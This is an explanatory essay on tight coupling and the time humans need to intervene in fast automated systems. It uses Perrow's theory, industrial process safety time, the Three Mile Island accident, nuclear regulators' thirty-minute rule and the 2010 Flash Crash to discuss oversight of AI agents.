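# Tight coupling and the speed of AI decisions: can humans oversee systems that act faster than they can respond?

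## Tight coupling, and the time a human needs to intervene

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can notice when the system is going wrong and correct it before it does lasting damage. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, a switch that works, and enough time to use it. Time is short when a system is tightly coupled to its surroundings, meaning that there is so little slack between them that a change in one affects the other before anyone can step in. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and air-defence batteries have been tightly coupled for decades, and AI systems that trade, drive or operate other software are becoming so.

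In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people cannot always intervene in time to change what a machine does, even though they made it. He accepted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, and human criticism, though always possible in theory, then comes too late to matter. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can react and brake.

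Wiener described human action as feedback, in which a person senses how things stand, acts, and senses again. The power to stop a machine is therefore useless to someone who does not learn in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he no longer senses what position he is in. He thought such a loss could disable a person as badly as paralysis. Wiener also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

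Another of Wiener's examples doesn't depend on great speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The gap between the factory's time scale and his own ruins him. Wiener's evidence consisted of fables and some checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them. He had no accidents to report. He concluded that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people should make sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

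### Perrow's two properties

The sociologist Charles Perrow provided terms for describing such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the characteristics of tight and loose coupling side by side.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
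| Order of steps | Fixed | Open to change |
| Method | One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers provided | Often at hand by luck |

Two cars a few metres apart at motorway speed are tightly coupled. When the front car brakes, the driver behind cannot delay, has no spare distance, and has hardly any alternative to braking. Perrow gives a university as an example of a loosely coupled system. If a teacher is absent, a colleague can take the class, and if a dean makes a bad decision, the university can delay or retract it.

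Some processes must finish within a certain period once they begin. For that reason, PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, classes hospitals as tightly coupled but not other health care organisations. Speed here is judged against how fast people think. According to an Ohio University course's *Book Review* of Perrow, a system in which everything happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times" is not tightly coupled. The same chemical reaction may therefore leave no slack for a person at a control desk but plenty for an electronic valve.

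Perrow's other property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers and operators did not foresee. For example, using waste heat from one stage of a chemical plant to warm another saves fuel but creates a hidden link between them, so a fault in one stage may cause a puzzling reading in the other. Where a system is also tightly coupled, Perrow expected what he called normal accidents, in which several small failures, each manageable alone, combine in a way nobody anticipated, and the consequences spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because the possibility of them is built into the system, though they may be very rare.

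Tight coupling and complexity vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact predictably, while a university has many unexpected interactions and enough slack to absorb them. Complexity lengthens the time people need to intervene, because they must first find out what is wrong, and tight coupling shortens the time they have. Perrow noticed that the two also require opposite kinds of organisation. Fast, invariant processes need immediate decisions from a centre that can see the whole system, while unusual combinations of small faults need operators on the spot who are free to think for themselves. He found no clear way to have both without massive and inefficient redesign.

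Coupling is to some extent a choice, however. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors, restricted what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Dulac and colleagues in safety engineering also find Perrow too pessimistic about systems that remain tightly coupled.

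### When an AI system is tightly coupled

An AI system is tightly coupled to its environment when its outputs take effect without review and the environment's reaction becomes its next input. Whether a model is tightly coupled depends on how it is connected. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer email. If the model drafts replies and a clerk sends them, a mistaken refund offer stays in a folder until the clerk reads it. If the model sends the replies itself and reads the responses, the shop has promised the refund within a second, the customer has accepted within a minute, and the model's next message builds on that acceptance.

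Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI applications have both of Perrow's properties. They are opaque, and they make and carry out decisions arguably faster than older accident-prone systems such as reactors. He was mainly concerned with systems that sit in large networks or compete with one another, as in cyberspace, on the battlefield, or in high-frequency trading (automated trading that competes on reaction times far below a second). He wrote that errors there are hard to detect and hard to halt in time. He argued by analogy, without measured response times, and called his suggestions for prevention largely speculative.

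Maas made an exception for algorithms that advise on criminal sentences. They may be biased, but courts and prisons act on their output at the pace of human institutions, at least for now, which gives people some leeway to spot errors. The same opaque model would leave less leeway if its output took effect directly. Maas therefore advised regulators to look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, and to limit a system's autonomy or speed outside the environment for which its makers intended it. He also warned that each added safety device, such as a monitor or tripwire, is one more part that can fail unnoticed or react in an unexpected way.

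Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged that AI models were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output directly to another. They expected this to change, and cited as an early example children who had ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents' knowledge. Their judgement dated quickly, because AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or an email account, act on the world and read the result.

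Bianchi and colleagues proposed keeping coupling low with a confirmation screen that asks the user whether to perform a given operation. Their example was a car in which a language model has access to the steering and brakes. Such a screen works well for an order of toys, where a short delay does little harm. In a moving car the benefit is less clear, because the screen loosens the coupling between the language model and the brakes but not between the car and the road. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 60 metres while a passenger takes two seconds to press "yes".

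### The timing condition

A person who watches a running system can prevent a given harm only if

*detection + understanding + decision + action + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm.*

The sum on the left is the response time. The quantity on the right is the time from the start of the fault until stopping can no longer prevent the damage in question. People tend to forget the last item in the sum. An operator may press the right button promptly but still have to wait for a valve to close, a ship to turn or a message to reach a thousand computers.

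Industrial engineers have worked with a version of this condition for years. They call the available time the process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. For a quantity that rises steadily, a first estimate takes one division:

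*process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change.*

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, applied this to the design of a para-xylene plant and then checked the estimates in a dynamic simulation. They describe the operator's task as "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act", and cite industry guidance that an operator should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if a safety alarm is to count as a layer of protection. In one scenario, they shut off the refrigerant to a condenser, which raised the gas temperature at the outlet of a compressor. The normal temperature was 62°C, the alarm sounded at 80°C and the equipment's limit was 120°C. For the operator to have 20 to 30 minutes, the temperature could rise by no more than one or two degrees a minute after the alarm, but in the simulation it rose much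 faster. In the other two scenarios, the pressure in the distillation column rose too fast when they blocked its outlet, and the liquid at its base fell too fast when they cut off the feed. They concluded that an alarm to a human could not count as effective protection in any of the three scenarios.

This is ordinary industrial practice. A designer estimates how fast the harm would develop and gives the job to a machine if a person would be too slow to respond. The same reasoning applies to AI with little change, but the numbers do not. The 20 to 30 minutes is a planning figure for trained staff at a control desk with a defined alarm and a known remedy, and someone supervising an AI system may have neither.

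There is also some confusion over when to start the clock. EEMUA's definition starts it at the failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it when the process reaches the level that triggers the automatic safety function, because it may be impossible to tell when the original fault occurred. A member of the committee for one of the main standards complained on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that engineers misuse the term so often that the committee was adding a new one. The choice matters a great deal for AI, because a clock that starts at the alarm leaves out the time before anyone knew there was a fault, and an AI system that makes a plausible mistake may not set off an alarm at all.

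Engineers also leave a margin. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden considers this figure somewhat arbitrary but agrees with the reason for a margin, because valves stick and sensors slow down with age. People also respond more slowly at four in the morning or when six alarms are sounding, so a fair test compares a slow human response with a fast-developing fault.

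Two invented cases show how much depends on the way harm grows. In the first, a faulty program loses a firm $1 million every second. If a supervisor needs three minutes to notice, understand and stop the fault, the firm loses $180 million. If hard training halves the supervisor's response time, the firm still loses $90 million. An automatic limit that halts the program after one second keeps the loss to $1 million. If the firm can survive a loss of at most $10 million, the harm becomes irreversible after ten seconds, and no amount of training will enable a person to diagnose an unfamiliar fault that quickly.

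In the second case an error doubles every 10 seconds, for example because one corrupt record produces two, and those two produce four. A response that takes two minutes allows 12 doublings, which make the error 2¹² = 4,096 times its original size. A quicker response helps far more here, since one minute allows only six doublings, or 64 times the original size. But the error is hardest to detect early on, when stopping it would prevent the most harm. Halfway through the two minutes it has reached less than 2 per cent of its final size, and a person watching a busy screen could easily take it for noise. Half of the final total appears in the last 10 seconds. Real processes eventually stop doubling because they run out of money, machines or records to corrupt, but they can do a great deal of harm before then.

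### What "too fast" can mean

People who call a system too fast to oversee may mean any of four problems, and solving one may not help with another.

The simplest case is a single act that happens too fast to interrupt. If an exchange executes an order in a thousandth of a second, nobody can stop it partway. Human judgement has to come before execution, through approval or a limit, or afterwards, through cancellation.

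Speed also increases the number of decisions that need checking. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a clerk who decides 100 claims a day makes one mistake a day, while a program that decides 100 claims a second makes one mistake a second. Bianchi and colleagues made the general point that at equal error rates a faster model produces more errors in less time. Each decision might be easy to check, but if a check takes a minute, the 360,000 decisions the program makes in an hour would take 6,000 hours to check. Quicker reflexes in supervisors would not help, but capping the number of decisions or checking a sample might.

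Operators can also fail to understand what a system is doing, even when it is slow. The *Book Review* of Perrow describes how operators under pressure settle on a tentative explanation, find that the first few readings agree with it, forget that it was tentative, and then treat every contrary reading as a mystery. They spend the available time on diagnosis. One remedy is to stop the system first and diagnose afterwards, so that understanding the problem adds almost nothing to the time needed to intervene. This requires a safe state to stop in, which a shop's email program has. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and a reactor continues to give off heat after the operators have shut it down.

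Finally, irreversibility is separate from speed, but it determines whether speed matters. If last night's backup is intact, a program that deletes a thousand files in a second has done little harm. Without a backup, even deleting one file a week may do permanent harm, though anybody could follow that pace. Backups, cooling-off periods and the right to cancel a transaction give people more time to undo an action, without slowing the machine or requiring people to react faster.

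### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight commonly distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

A supervisor on the loop has to intervene in time to change a process that is already running, which is why Maas concluded that the arrangement is not always viable when interactions are fast enough. A person in the loop does not face this limit, because nothing happens until they approve it. But waiting for approval takes time, which may be unacceptable where delay is dangerous, as with an emergency brake. The person also has to check each proposal before approving it, and people who approve long runs of sound proposals tend to stop checking, which is known as automation bias. Maas warned that a person in the loop, without broader measures, may serve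 mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

One system may use both arrangements within a few seconds. If a person approves the instruction "tidy up this mailbox" and an AI agent then deletes 2,000 messages, the person was in the loop for the instruction and at best on the loop for the deletions. It therefore matters which act the person approved and how much the system can do before it has to ask again.

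Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose dividing decisions by risk: AI would decide routine matters alone, humans would supervise moderate risks, and a person would make the final decision where the stakes are highest, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. They also say that people need to understand the system, a working means of intervention, and adequate time. The time requirement is hard to meet at the highest level of risk, because some of the gravest decisions must also be made the fastest. When a decision must be made within two seconds, requiring a person to make it does not give them time to think.

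In such cases, the remaining option is for people to set a limit in advance that a machine enforces without further human approval. The one-second cut-off in the trading example is one such limit. It lets people decide when there is no hurry, much as Wiener recommended. But like every safeguard in a tightly coupled system, it protects only against what its designers thought of. A limit on losses per second does not stop a program that loses money slowly, or one that makes money by breaking the law.

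## Three Mile Island and the rule that gives reactor operators thirty minutes

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and its core overheated and was severely damaged. The plant's automation was simple and involved no AI. Sensors measured pressures and temperatures, and pumps or valves operated when a reading crossed a set value. The automation started the emergency cooling within about two minutes, but the operators then turned most of the cooling off.

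### The first hours

In such a reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure until a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The plant had responded as designed. But the radioactive material in a shut-down reactor keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as before, so water still had to cover the core.

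| Time since the pumps stopped | Plant and automatic systems | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | Believe it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute | |
| 4½ minutes | | Stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil | Begin draining water from the system |
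| 11 minutes | An alarm signals water in the sump of the reactor building | Do not recognise a leak from the reactor |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because steam has mixed with the water | Shut down all four to protect them |
| About 2 hours 15 minutes | The water is below the top of the core | |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | | Close a backup valve and stop the leak |
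| About 3 hours 20 minutes | | Restore high-rate injection, but for only 18 minutes |

A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the relief valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

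The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps its pressure steady. As water escaped through the relief valve on top of this tank, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained to keep the system from filling completely, which would make the pressure hard to control, so they drained water from it.

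Other readings contradicted this picture. Pressure was falling while the pressurizer filled, which the crew had never seen happen together in the plant or in a simulator. The drainpipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), above the 200°F (93°C) that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust said afterwards. The printer that logged the alarms fell behind and then jammed.

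Eight minutes into the accident, Faust had also found that two closed valves were keeping backup water from the steam generators, and he opened them. The delay in supplying the water made no significant difference to the outcome, but finding and fixing this fault occupied the crew while they overlooked the more serious one.

Witnesses disagreed about who finally had the backup valve closed. It may have been a supervisor arriving for the next shift, or a representative of the reactor's manufacturer who asked about the valve in a telephone call soon after 6 a.m. One operator testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and the damage continued.

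The core could not be restored. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. It also estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the owners could repair the plant. The plant's physical barriers held back most of the radioactive material. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped into the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit.

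The crew had plenty of time by the timing condition in the previous section. The core stayed covered for roughly two hours, and closing the backup valve would have taken moments. The operators detected, decided and acted quickly, but they took more than two hours to understand what was happening and meanwhile kept acting on a mistaken diagnosis. According to the President's Commission, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open, if they had not cut back the emergency injection. Reacting faster would only have led them to cut it back sooner. Engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital likewise made a fault worse in 2012 while trying to fix it.

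### The thirty-minute rule

Nuclear regulators in several countries expect designers to assume that operators will do nothing at first, so a plant's automatic systems must keep it safe by themselves for a fixed period, commonly 30 minutes. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop quickly, and that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes". The association of western European regulators, WENRA, has a similar rule for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives, as examples of what a cautious safety analysis might assume, that operators take no action in the control room for 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for 60.

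The rule governs what designers may count on, so operators may still act earlier, for example by starting a safety system before it starts automatically or repairing one that has failed. But during the 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly, as long as the plant's sensor readings still show that it is needed. At Three Mile Island the operators did this four and a half minutes into the accident.

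ONR sets out the calculation as a series of times. Let T₁ be the moment when the control room learns that the plant needs a safety system, Tₚ the moment when the operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act, and T₃ the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The designer may not count on operators starting to act before

*T₂ = the later of (T₁ + 30 minutes) and Tₚ,*

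and the design passes only if

*T₂ + time to carry out the action < T₃.*

Suppose an alarm sounds one minute into a fault, the operators need 12 minutes to work out what is wrong, and the remedy takes 10 minutes. They might finish by minute 23, but the designer must assume that they start the remedy at minute 31 and finish at minute 41, so the automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until after that. If the diagnosis takes 50 minutes, the designer must assume that the remedy starts at minute 51.

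ONR acknowledges that the thirty-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators take, since any such figure would depend on the fault, the plant and the support that operators have. The rule is meant to make designers install automatic systems with enough capacity to cope alone, for example with enough cooling water in the tanks. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, surrounded by alarms and unsure what is happening. Three Mile Island fits that premise. But ONR also warns that available time may not be the main influence on how well operators perform, and lists training, procedures and the design of the controls among the other influences.

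At Three Mile Island, a 30-minute lock on the emergency cooling controls would have kept water flowing into the core through the most confused part of the accident. Evidence of a leak had begun to accumulate by then, but the crew went on misreading such evidence for almost two more hours. If nothing else had changed, they might have cut the water back at minute 31. The rule therefore needs to be paired with instruments that show operators what the plant is actually doing. ONR also expects a direct means of confirming that a safety system has operated correctly.

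The rule has fairly wide exceptions. An older plant that cannot meet it may rely on earlier human action if its owner shows why automation is not reasonably practicable and why the staff have time to respond. Owners of simpler facilities may argue that 30 minutes is excessive. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already attending to the load and faces only a few obvious faults, all with the same remedy of stopping. The rule also applies only to design basis faults, which designers have analysed and built the plant to withstand, and not to the severe accidents beyond them.

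ONR has been rewriting the principles behind this guidance. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026) says that consultation on a draft was to close on 18 September and that a final version was expected in December. The existing principle counts the 30 minutes from when the safety system starts. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, keeps the 30 minutes "unless appropriately justified" but counts them from the fault. If the final text keeps this wording, any delay in the alarm will count towards the operators' 30 minutes.

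### Are such accidents unavoidable?

Perrow took Three Mile Island as his main example of a normal accident. Within about 15 seconds, the pumps had stopped, closed valves had blocked the backup supply, the relief valve had stuck and the panel light had misled the crew. He thought neither better training nor more safety devices could rule out such combinations of failures in a plant of this kind.

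The strongest evidence against him, at least for this accident, is that it had almost happened before. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the US regulator had told other plants what their operators should do.

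The sociologist Andrew Hopkins drew on this history in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) to argue that ordinary failures of management explain the accident better than Perrow's theory does. Perrow answered such arguments by saying that large organisations receive warnings all the time and can tell only after an accident which ones mattered. Davis-Besse shows that engineers could have foreseen this particular combination by 1979, but not that they could foresee the next one.

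Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews trained constantly, watched one another's work, and let even junior sailors halt operations when they saw a danger. La Porte and Paula Consolini later reported that such organisations follow a strict hierarchy in routine work but pass decisions to whoever has the relevant skill when the pace rises. This was a direct reply to Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised enough for tight coupling and decentralised enough for complexity.

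The Berkeley group may not have studied the kind of system Perrow had in mind. The group also studied air traffic control, whose designers had built in slack, as Dulac and colleagues pointed out. A carrier's deck crew can wave off an approaching pilot, who flies round and tries again. These organisations may have been safe partly because they could delay operations when necessary.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected high-reliability theory to do well, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But he found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm.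 Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan also found that safeguards could create new dangers. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

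Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow more than his opponents. La Porte replied that the two views were not really in competition, because his group had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records and had never claimed that they could prevent every accident. Near misses can also support both sides. The fighters in Wisconsin received a false order, which supports Perrow, but someone stopped them in time, which supports the Berkeley group. Since both sides expect serious accidents to be rare, a few more decades without one would not settle the matter.

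Critics have also complained that coupling and complexity are too vague to test. If an analyst can call a plant complex after it has had an accident, nothing can disprove the theory. Perrow admitted in *Normal Accidents* that he had placed industries on his chart by judgement and knew of no reliable way to measure either property. Frederick Wolf tried to measure them for American oil refineries, and reported in 2001 that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases. That fits Perrow's theory, though a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak.

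The objection applies more to complexity than to coupling. Engineers can estimate coupling for a given fault as the number of minutes before damage becomes unavoidable, and the thirty-minute rule requires them to do so. Nobody has a comparable figure for interactions that designers failed to imagine. In its draft, ONR partly concedes Perrow's point by telling operators of the most hazardous facilities to plan for the possibility that their fault analysis is incorrect or incomplete.

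### Known faults and a safe state

The thirty-minute rule works only if designers know most of the faults in advance and the plant has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without the danger growing. A reactor still holds heat after shutdown, so turning it off is not enough to make it safe. The automatic systems must bring it to a safe state and hold it there, with power, water and working pumps, until people have had time to think. Engineers prefer fail-safe equipment, which moves to a safe state by itself when it breaks.

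Some AI systems, such as the shop's email program in the previous section, have a safe state that is easier to hold than a reactor's. Others cannot reach a safe state simply by stopping. An AI agent moving customer records between live databases, for example, may lose or duplicate orders if someone halts it halfway. Its designers would have to build in a safe state beforehand, perhaps by having the agent work in small batches and undo any unfinished batch when it stops.

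Dangerous faults are harder to identify in advance in a general-purpose AI model than in a reactor. A reactor's designers can specify which pressures and temperatures are dangerous and set an automatic response to each. An AI model's designers can set comparable limits on what it spends, how many records it changes or which systems it can reach. But they have no gauge that shows whether it has misunderstood its instructions, and an agent can do serious harm while staying within all of these limits. Its operators are then like the crew at Three Mile Island, whose panel light showed that the valve had been sent a signal to close, although it was still open.

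For this reason, the crane may be a better model for AI than the reactor. If an agent works on a copy of the database, its supervisor can stop it as easily as the driver stops the crane, even if they only suspect a problem.

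## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value and regained most of it in little more than half an hour. Investigators found no evidence of a typing error or a hacker, and the trading programs involved had mostly done what their owners intended. These programs followed fixed rules, so they were simple automation, not AI. But programs that each work properly can still fail together, and that applies to AI systems too. Unlike a reactor, which has one control room, a market has thousands of participants, each seeing little beyond its own trades and the public prices.

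A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The contract at the centre of the crash, the E-mini S&P 500, follows an index of 500 large US companies and was worth about $55,000 at the time. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money when shares fall. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers post one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell. They earn the difference and try to resell what they buy before its price changes. By 2010 high-frequency traders did much of this trading, using programs that reacted in thousandths of a second. No rule obliged anyone in the E-mini market to keep buying when prices fell.

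### The fall in futures

The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets. According to the report, investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

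This setting would have been cautious on most days. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that it would normally have spread the sale over perhaps several hours (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). On 6 May, volume was ten times higher than usual and the sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they keep only small holdings and soon began selling. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Investigators called this a "hot potato" effect because the programs were largely passing the same contracts to one another.

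Meanwhile, offers to buy were running out. Exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. According to Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC adviser who had worked on the investigation, the E-mini book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts that morning. That number fell below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, to 15,000 at 2:40 and to about 1,000 some four minutes later. Traders could easily have missed the decline, because the number of offers close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow. Trading volume was also high, which usually means that there are plenty of buyers.

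The last part of the fall was the fastest. Terrence Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the Senate hearing on 20 May that the price had dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second. Several participants had together sold 1,100 contracts worth about $58 million, a small amount in a market that traded 5.7 million contracts that day.

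At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The computer was programmed to pause trading whenever a cascade was about to move the price by more than six points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held a short auction to find a new opening price, as it did each morning. After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge.

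The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out why the market was collapsing, but it gave the programs, and any traders who already had a plan, time to place new offers to buy before the next sale. It also briefly stopped the contracts from circulating. The timing suggests that the pause helped a great deal, though a single recovery cannot show how much. Prices had already fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and some buyers might have come back without it.

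People had a little longer to stop the fund company's program. The steep part of the fall began at about 2:41, so a supervisor had roughly four minutes to react. But the program was following its instructions, and a supervisor could not have seen from its behaviour that it was dangerous. It kept selling until 2:51.

### How volume fed on itself

An invented example shows how a cautious setting can produce a very fast sale. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and a seller's program then starts to sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume. The result depends on how many times each of its contracts changes hands before someone keeps it:

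*this minute's volume = 10,000 + (trades per contract × 9% × last minute's volume).*

The table compares a market where the first buyer keeps each contract with one where machines buy and sell each contract among themselves, so that it trades 20 times.

| Minute | Seller's sales, 1 trade per contract | Total volume | Seller's sales, 20 trades per contract | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 28,000 |
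| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 2,520 | 60,400 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 5,436 | 118,720 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 10,685 | 223,696 |

With one trade per contract, the seller soon settles at about 989 contracts a minute and needs 76 minutes to sell 75,000. With 20 trades per contract, it finishes during the sixth minute. The 900 contracts it sells in the first minute create 18,000 contracts of extra volume. The program cannot distinguish this volume from real demand, so it sells 9 per cent of it in the next minute. Each contract sold leads the program to sell another 1.8 in the following minute.

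The tipping point is about 11 trades per contract. Below that, each contract sold leads to less than one further sale, and the volume levels off. Above it, the volume keeps growing until something breaks the loop, such as a pause in trading or a price low enough to attract buyers who want to keep the contracts. The seller could also have prevented this growth by programming in a minimum price or a minimum selling time of two hours.

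Albert Kyle, a finance professor who worked on the CFTC's analysis, gave the same explanation in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He wrote that the surge in volume made the 9 per cent program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

The exchange already had several pre-set limits. According to a CFTC statement, these included a band of 12 points around the last price, which blocked obviously mistaken orders, and a maximum of 2,000 contracts per order. These limits applied to one order at a time. The fund company's program sold in small amounts, so each order could pass while the total became too large for the market.

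### The collapse in individual shares

As futures recovered, many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) kept falling. Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent at its lowest point in the next, when investors traded almost 500,000 shares. It then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman was surprised that nobody in the market had found about $25 million to buy the shares at a 23 per cent discount.

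Some share prices became absurd. Market makers had to display a price at all times, so when they did not want to trade they offered to buy at a penny, expecting nobody to accept. When the real buyers withdrew, these placeholder offers, known as stub quotes, were the only ones left. Some investors had placed orders to sell at the best available price, which for shares in the consulting firm Accenture was briefly one cent.

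Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many of the orders came from small investors. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled these trades, which undid the most extreme errors. But the 60 per cent threshold excluded many heavy losses. An investor whose stop order sold a $40 share for $17, for example, did not get the share back, because the price had fallen by less than 60 per cent.

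Jim Bunning, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, objected at the hearing that the cancellations were arbitrary and bailed out sellers who had chosen to accept any price. The cancellations also created a risk for anyone willing to buy during the fall. Suppose a trader bought a share at $15 and resold it at $25. If the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the resale stand, the trader would have sold a share he did not own and might have to buy it back at $40. The CFTC and SEC found that uncertainty about which trades would stand could make firms less willing to buy in such conditions.

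### The dispute over causes

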